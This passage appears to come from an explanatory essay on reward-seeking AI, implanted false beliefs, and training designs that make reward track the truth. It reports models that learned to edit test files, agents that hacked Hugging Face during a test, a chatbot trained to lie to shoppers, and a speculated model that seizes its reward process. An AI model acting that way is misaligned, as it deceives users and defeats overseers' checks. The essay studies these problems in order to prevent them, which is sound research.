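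The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents' claims more often in its reasoning, so it may have been better at recalling them rather than more inclined to please the grader. To test this, the team looked only at answers in which the model correctly recalled who preferred what. The grader's influence on coding style still grew on average. However, on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the comparison rests on few cases.

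Another possibility is that a model that becomes a better programmer associates code more closely with graders than with users or executives. Højmark's team proposes, but has not run, a test that sets the grader's preferences against Python's official style guide, which is even more closely tied to code. The honesty results are harder to explain this way, because a promise to a supervisor isn't a matter of coding style.

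As a separate check, Højmark's team tested two models that had learned to cheat. Researchers at Redwood Research had trained them on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark's team compared each model with its unmodified original on the choice between comprehensions and loops. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the model that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the shifts were only 2 and 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so at least in gpt-oss-120b, the training seems to have taught the model more than how to edit them.

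METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked. This fits reward-seeking, but nobody tested whether copies of the agents given opposite beliefs about the scorer would have acted differently.

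### Reward as an end or as a means

A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to another end, such as protecting a goal that further training might remove. Højmark and colleagues call these terminal and instrumental reward-seeking. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both, and they don't conclude which kind they found. Both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards, as long as a grader is present and its verdict matters to them.

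A model with an instrumental motivation has no reason to please a grader once the grader can no longer affect anything the model cares about. A model with a final motivation might still look for something to please, and might even try to take control of the process that assigns reward.

In principle, the same method could separate these two motives. One copy of a model would learn that further training depends on the grader's scores, and the other that the scores only go into a statistical report. If the model wants approval only as protection, only the first copy should follow the grader. If it wants approval for its own sake, both copies should follow the grader, unless the model cares only about scores that training uses. Højmark's team did not try this.

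Their results are also relative. They show that the grader had more influence than users or the leadership, but an untested authority, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, might have had even more.

### How firmly implanted beliefs hold

All of this assumes that the models believed the documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. The model had no reason to doubt some of the claims, because they concerned events after its training data ended. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

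One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model may repeat this when asked without believing it, so the researchers also set tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Models trained on synthetic documents generally used all but the most absurd false claims in such tasks, and so did models given only a persuasive prompt.

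The two methods differed when the models' beliefs were challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against each claim over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Another model, Qwen3-32B, reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens and was told to look for contradictions, but no way of extending its reasoning consistently weakened the belief.

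Beliefs that contradict basic science were more fragile. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If believing a claim requires using it across situations, this model only partly believed the law.

Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones by the models' internal activity mostly classed the implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes specifically to pick out implanted falsehoods. These detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because a probe may respond to some oddity of the invented documents, such as how often they express surprise.

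A prompt can also be more effective at instilling beliefs than it was in that study. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, each introduced by a tag that stated the fact, so that the model would believe any new fact placed in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated a new fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. However, when a user pushed back and cited authoritative sources, the model gave up these beliefs more often than beliefs instilled by training on documents about the single fact.

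Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the false fact without mentioning the tag. The measured belief rose further, but a model could earn that reward just by hiding where the claim came from. They acknowledge that this makes the measure harder to trust. They read the model's internal activity before and after this training and found little sign that the model registered the tagged facts as false.

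Neither study tested beliefs about a model's own grader, which matter more to the model's choices than beliefs about cakes. Højmark's team found that its models could usually state the implanted preferences when asked, but didn't always use them in a task. A model that doesn't adjust its behaviour to its grader may therefore have failed to recall its belief about the grader during the task.

### Leaving a model with a useful false belief

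If believing that the grader rewards honesty cuts broken promises to 9%, a developer might implant that belief and leave it in place. The developer could also implant a more general belief that someone is always watching. The case for doing this is reasonable. The belief would guide the model's behaviour in situations the developer can't inspect, and implanted beliefs can survive argument and long reflection. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give a model better motives, and an honest model with one false belief may be safer than a dishonest model with none. The belief might also be needed only until a better method is available.

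How long a false belief about the grader would last depends on what the model experiences. A language model never bakes a cake, so nothing it does will contradict a false belief about baking temperatures, but everything it does tests its beliefs about being watched. Suppose an agent is 99% confident that someone checks half of its reports, and assigns a probability of 1% to the truth, that someone checks 5%. The agent sometimes makes honest mistakes, and a check always leads to a correction. Each uncorrected mistake multiplies the odds on the false belief by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The odds start at 99 to 1, so after eight uncorrected mistakes the truth is more probable than the false belief. If the agent had believed that someone checks every report, a single uncorrected mistake would have refuted that belief.

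This requires an agent that remembers earlier tasks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that AI systems that do much of AI research will learn continually from their interactions, at least by sharing notes. They would then probably discover that developers had lied to them about rewards, and stop trusting later descriptions of rewards or offers of deals.

That loss could be serious, because a reward-seeker that trusts its developers is easy to redirect. The developers can describe a new reward in the prompt, and the model will pursue it with little or no further training. The essay therefore recommends that developers describe rewards honestly, at least in a part of the prompt reserved for trusted statements. The loss is a forecast rather than an experimental result, but a developer who looks only at the model's present behaviour would miss the risk.

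Developers may also want a model to hold the opposite false belief, that it isn't being tested. As Sutradhar and Roger explain, a model that knows it is being tested may behave well only for the test. If a model learns that developers implant both beliefs, it has reason to doubt anything they tell it about who is watching.

False beliefs also have side effects. Synthetic documents work because the model applies their claims widely, so it will also apply them where the developer didn't intend. An agent that thinks people read every log may not report a server outage, since it assumes they already know. In Sutradhar and Roger's tests, training a model on documents about a single false fact also weakened its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

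The belief also doesn't improve the model's underlying motivation. A model that keeps promises because it believes the grader is watching is still motivated by the grader's approval, and its good record makes this harder to notice. Some training methods are meant to change the motivation itself. One is inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask the model for the unwanted behaviour during training.

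These objections are much weaker against a short experiment on a copy that nobody will deploy. Højmark's team needed false beliefs to find out what its models were pursuing, and the beliefs had to last only as long as the test. A false belief used as a lasting safeguard is most likely to fail in a capable model that works for long periods with little supervision, which is the kind of model a developer would most want to use it on.

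Often the developer can make a similar belief true instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false claim of success gains an agent 1 unit of reward if nobody checks it and loses the agent 4 if somebody does. If people check 5% of reports, the average gain from a false claim is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so an agent that wants only reward stays honest only while it overestimates the risk. If they check 25%, the average gain is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The agent then has a reason to tell the truth even if it learns exactly how often people check, provided the checks can detect a false claim.

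## What rewarding behaviour alone can and cannot enforce

An agent that keeps its promises for its users' sake and an agent that keeps them for its grader's approval can earn exactly the same reward. This suggests a general argument about training:

1. Reward depends only on what the evaluator observes.
2. A fitting motivation and an unfitting one can produce the same observed behaviour throughout training.
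3. Therefore, reward by itself cannot favour the fitting motivation.

Højmark and colleagues give a version of this argument for reward-seeking, but it applies just as well to false beliefs about caches.

### Testing the premises

In the first premise, "observes" has to cover everything that affects the reward, including measurements that no person looks at, such as test results. Read this way, the premise is true almost by definition, however much the evaluator sees. Lang and colleagues proved that partial observation creates further ambiguity, but even an evaluator who saw every command and every consequence would not see why the agent acted. Asking for written reasoning gives the evaluator more output to judge, but agents with different motives can write the same reasoning. If the evaluator also reads the learner's internal activity, the reward no longer depends on behaviour alone, and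 the argument doesn't apply as it stands.

The second premise requires only that such pairs of motivations exist, and real cases are easy to find. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, and an X-ray classifier that learned to recognise the hospital instead of pneumonia. Both looked correct on the training data. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that if a model can tell when someone is evaluating it, good behaviour in a finite set of tests doesn't uniquely determine whether it is aligned, because several kinds of model could pass the same tests and behave differently elsewhere.

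But for any particular pair of motivations, the premise fails once training includes a task where the two lead to different rewards. This tends to happen sooner when such tasks are more common. If one task in 10,000 is of this kind and training draws 5,000 tasks at random, there is a 61% chance that it includes no such task.

### Can training separate the motivations?

Widening the range of training tasks works well against the mistake about the cache, because that mistake would reduce the agent's reward if some outages lasted longer.

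Widening the training distribution works less well against reward-seeking. As in the earlier example of 100 coding tasks, a reward-seeker that understands its grader earns at least as much reward as an agent with the designer's goal, whether the grader is right or wrong. The agent with the designer's goal has an advantage only on tasks where the reward-seeker misjudges its grader, and training on those tasks may just teach the reward-seeker to judge the grader better. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a wider training distribution may not remove reward-seeking.

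Another reply appeals to the learner's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to learn some things more easily than others. When two motivations earn the same reward, the fitting one may be easier to learn, which is consistent with the behavioural selection model. But then the bias favours the fitting motivation and the reward does not, so the argument's conclusion still holds. A designer who relies on the bias needs evidence about it.

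One objection is that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Two agents that behave identically and receive the same reward may still have different parameters, and a policy-gradient update changes parameters. Suppose an agent clears the cache with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the sum of two influences: a sound response to evidence that the cache is old, and a response to the error message alone. Each influence is the product of two equal parameters, much as in a simple two-layer network. In training, both cues always appear together.

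In agent A, the parameters are 1.4 and 1.4 for the sound influence, and 0.2 and 0.2 for the other. In agent B they are the other way round. Both have z = 1.96 + 0.04 = 2, so both clear the cache 88% of the time. Now a rewarded run moves each parameter by 0.1 times its effect on z, which equals the parameter it is multiplied by:

| | Sound influence, before and after | Unsound influence, before and after | z afterwards |
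|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.96 → 2.37 | 0.04 → 0.05 | 2.42 |
| Agent B | 0.04 → 0.05 | 1.96 → 2.37 | 2.42 |

The same reward strengthened a sound habit in one agent and an unsound one in the other, much as we would expect from Turner's account. The agents still behave identically, so they still receive the same rewards as each other.

The update can also make their behaviour diverge. If agent A's sound influence were a single parameter of 2, with no other influence, the same step would raise z only to 2.1. Agent B would then clear caches more often than agent A, and later rewards could differ. So identical behaviour at one moment doesn't guarantee identical training afterwards. But the unsound habit grows faster here because of how the network implements it, and if the two structures were exchanged, the sound habit would grow faster. A designer who understood these structures could use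 them, but reward doesn't provide that understanding.

### Dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes

A similar difficulty arises when an observer tries to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. Suppose a program fails a correct test, and the agent changes the test instead of the program. Perhaps the agent wants a working program but believes, with 90% confidence, that the test is wrong. It then expects to end up with a working program with probability 0.9 if it changes the test and 0.1 if it changes the program. Or perhaps the agent knows that the test is right and only wants a pass. Changing the test guarantees a pass, while trying to repair the program leads to one 60% of the time.

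A third, stranger explanation is that the agent wants a broken program but reasons so badly that it always picks the option it expects to serve that goal worst.

| Explanation | Value of changing the test | Value of changing the program | Choice | Choice after learning that the test is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good goal, false belief | 0.9 | 0.1 | Test | Program |
| Bad goal, true belief | 1 | 0.6 | Test | Test |
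| Opposite goal, false belief, reversed reasoning | −0.9 | −0.1 | Test | Program |

Correcting the belief separates the first explanation from the second, but not from the third. No other experiment on behaviour could separate the first from the third either, because reversing both the goal and the reasoning leaves every choice unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They were concerned with an AI that watches people and tries to infer what they want. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. The pair fits the observed policy π if

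p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner, meaning a map from reward functions to policies, that produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. So even an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation can't rule out any goal from that alone. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever policy the observer adopts to serve the person, its shortfall under some possible goal is at least half the worst possible.

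One might hope to exclude strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits π contains enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. But very short additions to π are enough to construct three absurd pairs:

- a person with no goals, and a planner that always returns π
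- a person whose only goal is to do whatever π does, and a planner that takes the best immediate action
- a person whose only goal is to avoid doing what π does, and a planner that takes the worst immediate action

These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Similarly, reversing both parts of a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Both results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

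Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is anchoring bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a shopper's goals would have to specify how large each such error is.

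Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for people to agree as often as they do about one another's goals and errors, they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour make such assumptions explicitly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that assume people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Even with that assumption, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

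Watching an agent in more environments reduces that remaining ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an experimenter who rearranges a maze and watches an optimal agent in each version. An agent that always turns left might like the left-hand exit or dislike something on the right. Moving the walls can show which is true. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because their observer already knows the whole policy but doesn't know how well the agent reasons.

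Researchers can also drop the assumption that a person's beliefs are true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) treats the agent's reward function, its beliefs about how the world works and how the world actually works as three separate unknowns. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), a standard method failed to recover users' goals from misguided actions when it assumed that the users understood the system, but succeeded when researchers first estimated what the users believed. Marklund and Van Roy's grid robot also recovered a mistaken person's goals. These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because each method assumes something about how people turn goals and beliefs into choices.

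Training produces a motivation instead of inferring one, but it shares a limit with inference. If complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its goal, a reward calculated from that behaviour is the same whichever of the compatible goals the agent has. The theorem doesn't refute the reply about inductive biases, because a neural network's biases may differ greatly from a preference for short programs. An observer who can examine the network may also find that it computes one of these goals and not another.

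### When behaviour leaves beliefs open

An agent's behaviour may not reveal its beliefs, even if we know its goal and assume it reasons perfectly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome. The first treatment succeeds for 40% of patients and the second for 60%, so the AI prescribes the second.

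Some patients then take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a good level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything the AI has observed but disagree about these patients:

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Success in training, according to either model | 40% | 60% |
| Success with fixed blood pressure, true model | 20% | 80% |
| Success with fixed blood pressure, false model | 80% | 40% |

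An AI with the false model earns as much reward as one with the true model until it treats a patient who takes the second drug, when it prescribes the wrong treatment. Given only the training data, the second treatment could be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better than the first for such patients, so the data can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that data of this kind can sometimes rule out a decision in new conditions, and that this tends to be easier when those conditions were already common in training.

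If training had included patients on the second drug, acting on the false model would have lowered the agent's reward. This suggests that an agent that performs well under enough different conditions must understand what causes what.

### Why robust agents need causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a precise version of this claim. They consider an agent that makes a single decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Their first theorem makes five main assumptions:

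- The utility function is known and stays the same.
- The decision doesn't affect the environmental variables that influence the utility.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent knows which change has occurred, and has the best policy for every change in a large class.
- This class includes every "local" change, which alters one variable without reference to the others, and every random mixture of such changes.

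In almost all environments that satisfy these assumptions, the agent's policies are enough to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that influence the utility, and the probabilities of their values. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one in which a variable changes how much the utility fluctuates but not its average. If the agent falls short of the best possible utility by at most a small amount δ, its policies determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ.

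The proof works by finding mixtures of changes at which the agent switches decisions. A simplified example shows how a switch reveals a belief. Suppose an agent has to flag outdated caches. Flagging a good cache costs 1 and missing an outdated one costs 4, so it should flag a cache if the probability that it is outdated is above 20%. In fact 5% of caches are outdated. An experimenter now makes a cache outdated with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The agent should start flagging when

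q + (1 − q) × 0.05 = 0.2

which gives q ≈ 0.158. An observer who sees the switch there can work backwards to the 5%. An agent that thinks 10% of caches are outdated switches too early, at q ≈ 0.111. In the original environment, this agent flags nothing and earns as much as an accurate agent. At q = 0.13 it flags every cache and loses about 0.83 per task, compared with 0.69 for an agent that flags none. Varying the conditions has turned a harmless false belief into a costly one.

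Richens and Everitt say that the policies are "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which means that someone with the policies could work out the model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses such a model when it decides, or that reward training will produce an agent this robust. If the training data don't determine the causal relations, no training method can produce such an agent from those data alone.

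### General agents and world models

Many real tasks violate the second assumption, because an agent's actions change the environment it later faces. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) deal with this case in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with finitely many states, where every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities of moving between states don't change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the full state and doesn't choose at random.

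They give the agent goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or alternatives between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then, for n greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ that satisfies

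|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between incompatible goals. Suppose that restarting a server fixes it 70% of the time. The agent must restart it on ten occasions when it is down, but must first commit to getting either at most k successes or more than k. A competent agent commits to "more than k" for k up to 6 and to "at most k" from 7 upwards, which shows that it expects about seven successes. An agent that believed the rate was 40% would switch at k = 4. Its choice there would succeed only about 5% of the time, while the other choice would succeed about 95% of the time, so it would fail the requirement unless δ was very large.

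The theorem allows large relative errors about rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with a probability of 0.5, and at most 0.015 for an event with a probability of 0.01. The second limit is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the rare event as impossible.

Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a model of their environment. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal about the next state and still reveal nothing about the probabilities of moving between states. They also trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption of their theorem about longer-term goals, but they could still recover fairly accurate models of the environment from agents that did well on average.

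Later work relaxes the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state, and requires success at far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of tests. An agent that always bets on the less likely of two outcomes has a chance of success 18% below the best possible when the probabilities are 55% and 45%, and 89% below when they are 90% and 10%. Strong average performance therefore rules out frequent large errors more firmly than frequent small ones.

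Nayebi also shows that good performance doesn't generally determine the hidden processes when an agent sees only part of the state. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so the agent only has to make the distinctions that matter for its predictions. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

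### Models that are accurate only where value depends on it

A learner with limited capacity may do better if it ignores everything irrelevant to its task. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposes that such learners should build models that are accurate only where this affects their estimates of value. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates:

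(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) ]

This is the average reward in state s plus the discounted average value of the next state under v, one of the given value functions.

Suppose a request to a server produces reply A or reply B, each half of the time, but a learner's model predicts A every time. If the next state has a value of 5 after either reply, the learner's estimate of the average value is 5, which is correct. The learner therefore plans perfectly despite its false prediction, and reward on this task will not correct it. If a new task gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 10, the true average is still 5, but the learner's estimate is 0. Training on both tasks would favour a model that predicts the replies correctly.

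Grimm argues that this principle helps to explain the success of several systems that plan with learned models, including MuZero, which learned to play board games and video games. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that conventional methods may put effort into modelling irrelevant aspects of the environment. Leaving these out helps a designer who wants good performance on a fixed task, but it means that success on that task is weak evidence that the learner's beliefs about anything else are true.

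This doesn't conflict with the theorems on world models, which assume the agent succeeds at goals that together test every transition in the environment. If the set of value functions includes one that is 1 after reply A and 0 otherwise, a value-equivalent model must give the correct probability of A. As designers add tasks that depend on new distinctions, a model must be more accurate to earn full reward.

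### What varied reward leaves unchanged

Varied reward can therefore force a successful learner to have true beliefs, or at least accurate expectations, about whatever affects its reward in the conditions it faces. This may be enough to correct a learner that mistakes a server outage for an outdated cache.

Rewarding behaviour alone doesn't improve the learner's goal. Richens and Everitt take the utility function as given, and Richens and colleagues give the agent its goals. Both sets of proofs apply equally to harmful and good goals. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their main result: a sufficiently complete causal model lets an agent find the best policy for any goal that concerns the variables in the model. An agent that wants to mislead its users would benefit from an accurate model of them as much as an agent that wants to help.

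If we treat the reward itself as the utility, the grader's standards are among the things that influence it. An agent that earns high reward under many different graders then needs an accurate model of how graders judge, whether it wants their approval or wants to do the work well. That model also makes a reward-seeker more effective.

Other false beliefs remain because reward never depends on whether they are true. Suppose an agent that advises on business plans falsely believes that the plans people like usually succeed. If users rate its advice as soon as they get it, even thousands of ratings from many countries won't correct this belief, because none of them depends on what happened to the businesses.

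## Training designs that correct what is rewarded

Designers can keep rewarding outputs while making the reward depend more on what is true. They can show evaluators the consequences of an output before asking for a rating, or infer what evaluators believed when they rated it. They can also use another model to search the record for things the evaluator missed, or have the learner output a confidence estimate and reward it for accuracy in that estimate.

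### Feedback after the consequences

The real consequences of advice can take months to appear, and it may be unethical to let people act on bad advice just to collect ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates what a user does after a conversation and what happens as a result. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating.

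The main test uses a chatbot that advises shoppers. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. The chatbot can see this in a table of features, but the shopper can't. The shopper's true utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy a television without 8K. If they could buy a suitable television, their utility would be the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid, so at most 1. If the chatbot is honest, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. If it falsely claims that the cheapest television has 8K, the shopper expects a utility of 1 and gives a high rating.

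The shopper's estimate before seeing the outcome, and the estimate that uses the simulator, are

V_before = Σ b(s | z) U(s, z)

V_after = Σ w(s) U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, z is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) is the average utility of what the shopper then does. The shopper gives state s the probability b(s | z), and the simulator gives it the probability w(s). The chatbot's words affect z, so they can still change what the shopper buys, but they no longer change the estimate of how the purchase turns out.

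This helps even if the simulator is inaccurate. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that the recommended television has 8K, whatever the chatbot told the shopper. Buying it then has an average utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so the lie earns less than the honest answer. The true chance is zero, so 20% is too high, but the chatbot can't raise it further by lying more persuasively. So the simulator can even be the chatbot's own model, as long as its prompt leaves out the conversation.

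This protection fails when the simulator is wrong in the learner's favour. If it estimated the chance at 90%, buying would have an average utility of 0.8, and the lie would be rewarded. With enough training, the chatbot could learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. A learner that simulates the consequences of its own actions is also likely to repeat its mistakes in the simulation. If the coding agent wrongly believes that clearing the cache repaired the program, it will simulate a program that keeps working, and a reviewer who sees that simulation will approve. Only a real outcome could expose this kind of sincere mistake, though the simulation can still expose deliberate lies.

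In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B simulated the shopper and gave the ratings. Liang's team used these ratings to train a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, with a policy-gradient method. Ratings and utility both ranged from −1 to 1.

| Feedback in training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

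Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. On a scale from 1 to 5, people at first rated the chatbots trained with immediate feedback and those trained with hindsight almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 for immediate feedback and 3.71 for hindsight. The rate of regret, which depended on whether buyers returned their purchase, was 64% with immediate feedback and 23% with hindsight. People judged only the finished chatbots, so this doesn't test how well hindsight ratings from real people would work in training.

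Training on shopping alone also affected performance on other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, the original model's average accuracy was 0.44. It rose to 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback and fell to 0.43 after training with immediate feedback.

The simulation also has to run long enough to include the important consequences. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees N further steps, the error in comparing the utility of two policies is at most γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 6.3 for 10 steps and 0.09 for 50. It covers only the error from leaving out what happens after the simulated period, not errors in the simulation itself. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the causal links in a long process with many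 stages, and starting a business is such a process.

### Allowing for what the evaluator believed

A designer can also leave the evaluator's information as it is and interpret the rating differently. With the simulated claw, for example, the designer could treat people's praise as approval of holding the ball, which they believed they saw, rather than of what the claw actually did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when this recovers what the evaluator wants.

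Lang's earlier work with Foote and others described an evaluator's belief as a probability for every possible run. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic, and assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or has a security hole. Let λ_f(τ) be how strongly feature f is present in run τ, ε_f(o) how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after observing o, and R_f how much the evaluator values it. The true return and the feedback are then

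G(τ) = Σ λ_f(τ) R_f

G_obs(o) = Σ ε_f(o) R_f

A human belief model consists of the features, λ, ε and the set of values R that the designer considers possible. The designer uses the feedback to find R, then uses R to calculate the true return.

In one of their examples, an evaluator sees a valid piece of code with a security hole and misses the hole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator rates this code 2, then notices the same kind of hole in a second valid piece and rates that piece −3. A designer who knows what the evaluator noticed can infer that validity is worth 2 and a hole −5, so the first piece also deserves −3. But if the evaluator never notices a hole, the ratings contain no information about holes, and a reward that favours them fits the feedback as well as one that penalises them.

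Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback determines the return of every run. This holds if the true features of every possible run are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believed were present in what they saw. The evaluator can make mistakes but must sometimes notice each kind of problem.

Designers can't list all of an evaluator's features, so they may have to use a substitute model with different ones. The substitute covers the true model if, for every set of values the true model allows, the substitute has values that produce the same returns and feedback. Lang and Forré prove that if the substitute covers the true model and is complete, then any of its values that reproduce the evaluator's feedback also give the true return. This is because covering guarantees that some values in the substitute reproduce both the feedback and the true return, and completeness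 guarantees that any others with the same feedback give the same return.

They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The hand can move or press, and a press is worth 1 if the hand is on the button and 0 otherwise. The hand and button start in diagonally opposite cells, and a run lasts three steps. The evaluator watches from below and sees which column the hand is in, but not which row. The evaluator therefore notices a move only if the hand changes column, but notices every press.

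Suppose the hand moves into the button's column, does something the evaluator can't see, and then presses. The unseen action may have moved the hand onto the button or pushed it against one of two walls. An evaluator who considers these three possibilities equally likely rates the run at 1/3. Standard RLHF would credit this rating to a press beside the button as well as to a press on it. In another run, the hand presses as soon as it reaches the column. The evaluator knows that the hand is still beside the button, and gives 0. A designer who knows these beliefs can combine the two ratings:

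1/3 = 1/3 × R(on) + 2/3 × R(beside), with R(beside) = 0

This gives R(on) = 1, which is correct.

The evaluator in this example ignores the grid's orientation and distinguishes only whether the hand is on the button, beside it or diagonally opposite. A designer who knows that orientation doesn't matter can use a substitute model that lists all 16 arrangements of hand and button separately. The substitute must allow only rewards for pressing, and rotating or reflecting the grid must not change them. This model covers the evaluator's model and is complete.

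If the designer drops the rule about rotation and reflection, the substitute still covers the evaluator's model but is no longer complete. A reward could then add 1 for a press in one arrangement with the hand beside the button, and subtract 1 for a press in the same arrangement turned upside down. The two arrangements look identical from below, so the changes cancel in the evaluator's estimates and no feedback can rule out such a reward. A more permissive model is more likely to cover the evaluator's, but it can leave more of the reward undetermined.

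For practical use, Lang and Forré propose replacing the list of features with the internal activity of a capable language model. The model would first read only what the evaluator saw, and the designer would train a linear probe to predict the evaluator's ratings from the model's activity. The designer would then apply the same probe while the model reads the full run. If the evaluator also lacks the skill to understand what they see, the designer could prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, weaker version of the model. Lang and Forré call these ideas preliminary and report no experiments. They note that a model told to imitate a person may not change its internal activity to match.

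*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Abdulhai and others (2025) that also models evaluators' beliefs. Li and colleagues object that such methods are of limited use in open-ended work because they need known answers or measurable beliefs for each task.

Belief models correct for an evaluator who misjudges what the learner did, but they depend on the designer's beliefs about the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator misses a security hole in some code and rates the code 2, but the designer wrongly thinks they noticed the hole. If other ratings show that validity is worth 2, the designer will conclude that the evaluator doesn't mind security holes.

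### A monitor that learns alongside the agent

Li and colleagues treat training as a game between an agent and a monitor, a second model that looks for what the evaluator can't see. The agent completes a task and earns a reward R_obs based on what the evaluator sees, which is often just the result. The monitor reads the whole run and reports whether the agent was deceptive. A third model, the verifier, stays fixed during training and gives this report a score V.

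Monitor's reward = V

Agent's reward = R_obs − λV

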